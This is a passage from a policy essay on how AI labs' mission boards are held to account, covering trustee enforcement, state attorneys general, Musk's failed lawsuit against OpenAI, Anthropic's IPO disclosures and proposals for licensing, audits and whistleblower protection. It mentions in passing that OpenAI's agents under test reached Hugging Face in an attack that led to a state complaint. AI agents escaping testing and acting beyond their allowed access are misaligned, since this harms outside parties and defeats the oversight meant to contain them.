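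Anthropic could correct much of this imbalance by also giving an outside body, such as a university or a safety nonprofit, the right to sue trustees who neglect the mission. That body would need its own budget, and Anthropic should have no say over who runs it.

### Attorneys general

Usually only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue its directors for breaching their duties. The attorney general can ask a court to recover a charity's assets or block a deal that would misuse them. This normally requires evidence that directors enriched themselves, used the assets for the wrong purpose or were seriously careless. A board that made an honest mistake about a model's safety would probably be safe from such a suit.

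The restructuring agreements give the attorneys general a simpler claim. If the OpenAI Foundation gave up control of the company without giving California the required notice, the state would only have to prove that it was not notified, not that the deal was unwise.

California's right to hire experts at the Foundation's expense helps with a shortage of staff, but it applies only when OpenAI proposes a change that it must notify the state about. An attorney general who wanted to examine how the SSC had handled a model would probably have to pay for the experts. The office also deals with fraud, pollution and many other matters, and it may have few lawyers who can follow an argument about monitoring AI agents.

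Elected attorneys general also have to consider voters and employers. California collects a lot of tax from AI companies, and OpenAI could threaten to leave. But suing an unpopular technology company can also win votes. California's attorney general has sued both the Foundation and the PBC in the complaint that covers the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint seeks an injunction and civil penalties, which a state can also seek against ordinary companies. The lawsuit is good evidence that the state will act after a public scandal, but a quiet decline in the committee's influence would attract less attention.

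Jesse Fried told Fortune that OpenAI's guardians are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023." This seems too strong, because OpenAI's directors now work under written agreements with two attorneys general, and the directors who fired Sam Altman did not. But the agreements mostly restrict changes to OpenAI's structure, so Fried's claim fits everyday decisions better.

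Because Anthropic has never been a charity, attorneys general probably have no special power to make its trustees follow the Trust's purpose, though they can enforce consumer protection and other general laws against the company.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued in March 2024 and refiled the case in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026).

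Musk made two main claims. The first was that the donations had created a charitable trust, which obliged OpenAI to use the money for a particular public purpose. He claimed that its leaders had broken that obligation. The second was unjust enrichment, meaning that Altman and Greg Brockman had gained wealth they had no right to keep. Musk also sued Microsoft as OpenAI's partner.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that Musk demanded up to $134 billion and the removal of both men. Musk also wanted the court to end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

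Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts, and that they were not specific enough to create a charitable trust. The lawyers also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. They said Musk had once proposed a for-profit structure himself, on the condition that he keep control.

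On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft.

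Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Fortune (2026), the judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult because when Musk's time to sue ran out is a question of fact, and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings.

The jury answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limits, The Decoder reports. It therefore did not rule on Musk's allegations that his gifts had created a charitable trust, that OpenAI's leaders had broken it and that they had enriched themselves unjustly. It also did not decide whether the October 2025 restructuring was lawful. OpenAI cannot fairly cite the verdict as proof that it kept its promises, and Musk's loss does not mean that an attorney general with a better-timed case would lose.

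Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for donors when a charity changes gradually. In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the new subsidiary, and a donor who sued then would have struggled to show much harm. By 2024 the harm was easier to argue, but the jury found that Musk had waited too long after he knew enough to sue. Future donors to mission-driven labs would be wise to get specific written conditions and to object to the first change that breaks them.

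Musk also had reasons to sue that other donors lack. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, OpenAI's lawyers called the case a tactic to slow a competitor, which Musk denied. Musk's own company, xAI, would have gained if a court had removed OpenAI's leaders, whether or not the charity benefited. A rival can afford years of litigation that would ruin an ordinary donor, but it may seek remedies that serve its own interests better than the public's.

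Even so, without the case, the public might never have seen the testimony about Altman's dismissal or learned that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.

### What Anthropic must now publish

Before its IPO, Anthropic could keep its trust agreement private. It filed the agreement with its prospectus in October 2026, as one of the 33 exhibits that Rijo examined. The exhibits also include the founders' agreement and the company's charter documents and bylaws. Lawyers outside the company can now study the Trust's terms without relying on Anthropic's summaries.

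Since its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic has also had to report its finances every quarter and disclose a director's departure within four business days. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, Anthropic must normally describe the disagreement. These rules did not yet apply to it when Jay Kreps left the board in May 2026, and outsiders could only guess why he left.

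Companies may still black out contract terms that they consider confidential and that would not be important to investors. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, but Anthropic withheld the targets. Directors deciding whether to delay a model would know how close the company was to missing a target, but the public would not, even though this could be one of the strongest pressures on the board.

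These rules exist to help people decide whether to buy stock. The prospectus gives investors a good idea of the company's obligations, including $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, which *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) lists among the prospectus's main revelations. But a disagreement between the trustees and the directors over safety may stay private if it is unlikely to affect the share price. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly and played down how much Anthropic would pay for safety.

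Shareholders who lose money because a company misled them can sue under securities law, without owning $2 million of stock. If Anthropic falsely said that its board reviewed every major release, investors might have a case once the truth came out and the share price fell. They would also have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. The risk of a lawsuit gives Anthropic a good reason to be truthful about its safeguards, but also a reason to promise less.

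Delaware requires every PBC to give its stockholders a statement on its public benefit at least every two years. The directors choose the goals and the standards for measuring progress, and the company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it.

Anthropic has promised to report publicly every year, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with about two pages of commentary from the Trust. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that the company owes the public "an honest accounting." But the report covers broad aims, such as stronger democracy and shared prosperity, that depend on many people outside Anthropic. Readers could learn more about the board from a list of decisions that the trustees or directors had changed.

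### Whether the law should do this work instead

Daniel Colson, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley all want governments to take on some of the work that now falls to mission boards. New laws could address the boards' weaknesses in several ways:

- Licensing would require permission before a lab trained or released a sufficiently dangerous model. The rule would also bind competitors, so a cautious lab would not lose its customers to a careless one.
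- Required audits would give outside experts a legal right to inspect models and internal tests. A safety committee would then have a source of information besides the managers it supervises.
- Whistleblower protection would let employees report a danger without risking their jobs or their stock. An engineer who disagreed with the decision to continue OpenAI's tests in June 2026 could have told a regulator before the agents reached Hugging Face.
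- Public seats would put directors chosen by a government or another public body on a lab's board. They could see confidential plans and question executives, but the other directors could outvote them, and they would have the same legal duties as everyone else on the board.

Licensing addresses the largest gap, which is that no board can restrain another company. It also gives officials the most power. Licensed companies can capture a regulator by offering its staff jobs or becoming its main source of technical advice. A president could threaten to refuse a license unless a lab helped with surveillance or punished a critic. A lab's leaders are also harder to restrain when they have the government on their side.

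American practice in 2026 gives both camps reason to worry. In September the White House accepted a "morally binding" commitment that left audits to the companies' own boards, which is very light supervision. Earlier in the year it had opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. That may have been wise, but without a licensing law with set criteria, outsiders cannot easily tell a sound objection from a political one. Hoffman and colleagues listed "Trump risk" alongside founder control and losses in their headline about Anthropic's prospectus.

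OpenAI's reported proposal to give the federal government 5% of several AI companies would make it harder to hold directors to their public duties. A government with tens of billions of dollars in AI stock would have some of the same reasons as other shareholders not to delay a profitable model.

The risk that a regulator will be captured is a reason to limit its powers, but it is a weak argument for leaving decisions to boards, which can be captured too. A licensing law could require officials to publish their reasons and let companies challenge a refusal in court. The public also has more ways to correct a bad regulator than a bad trustee, because legislators can change the law and voters can replace the legislators. Audits and whistleblower protection carry less risk of abuse than licensing, since they mainly give outsiders information without letting an official choose which models reach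 the market. Governments could start with those two while they debate who should be able to stop a release.
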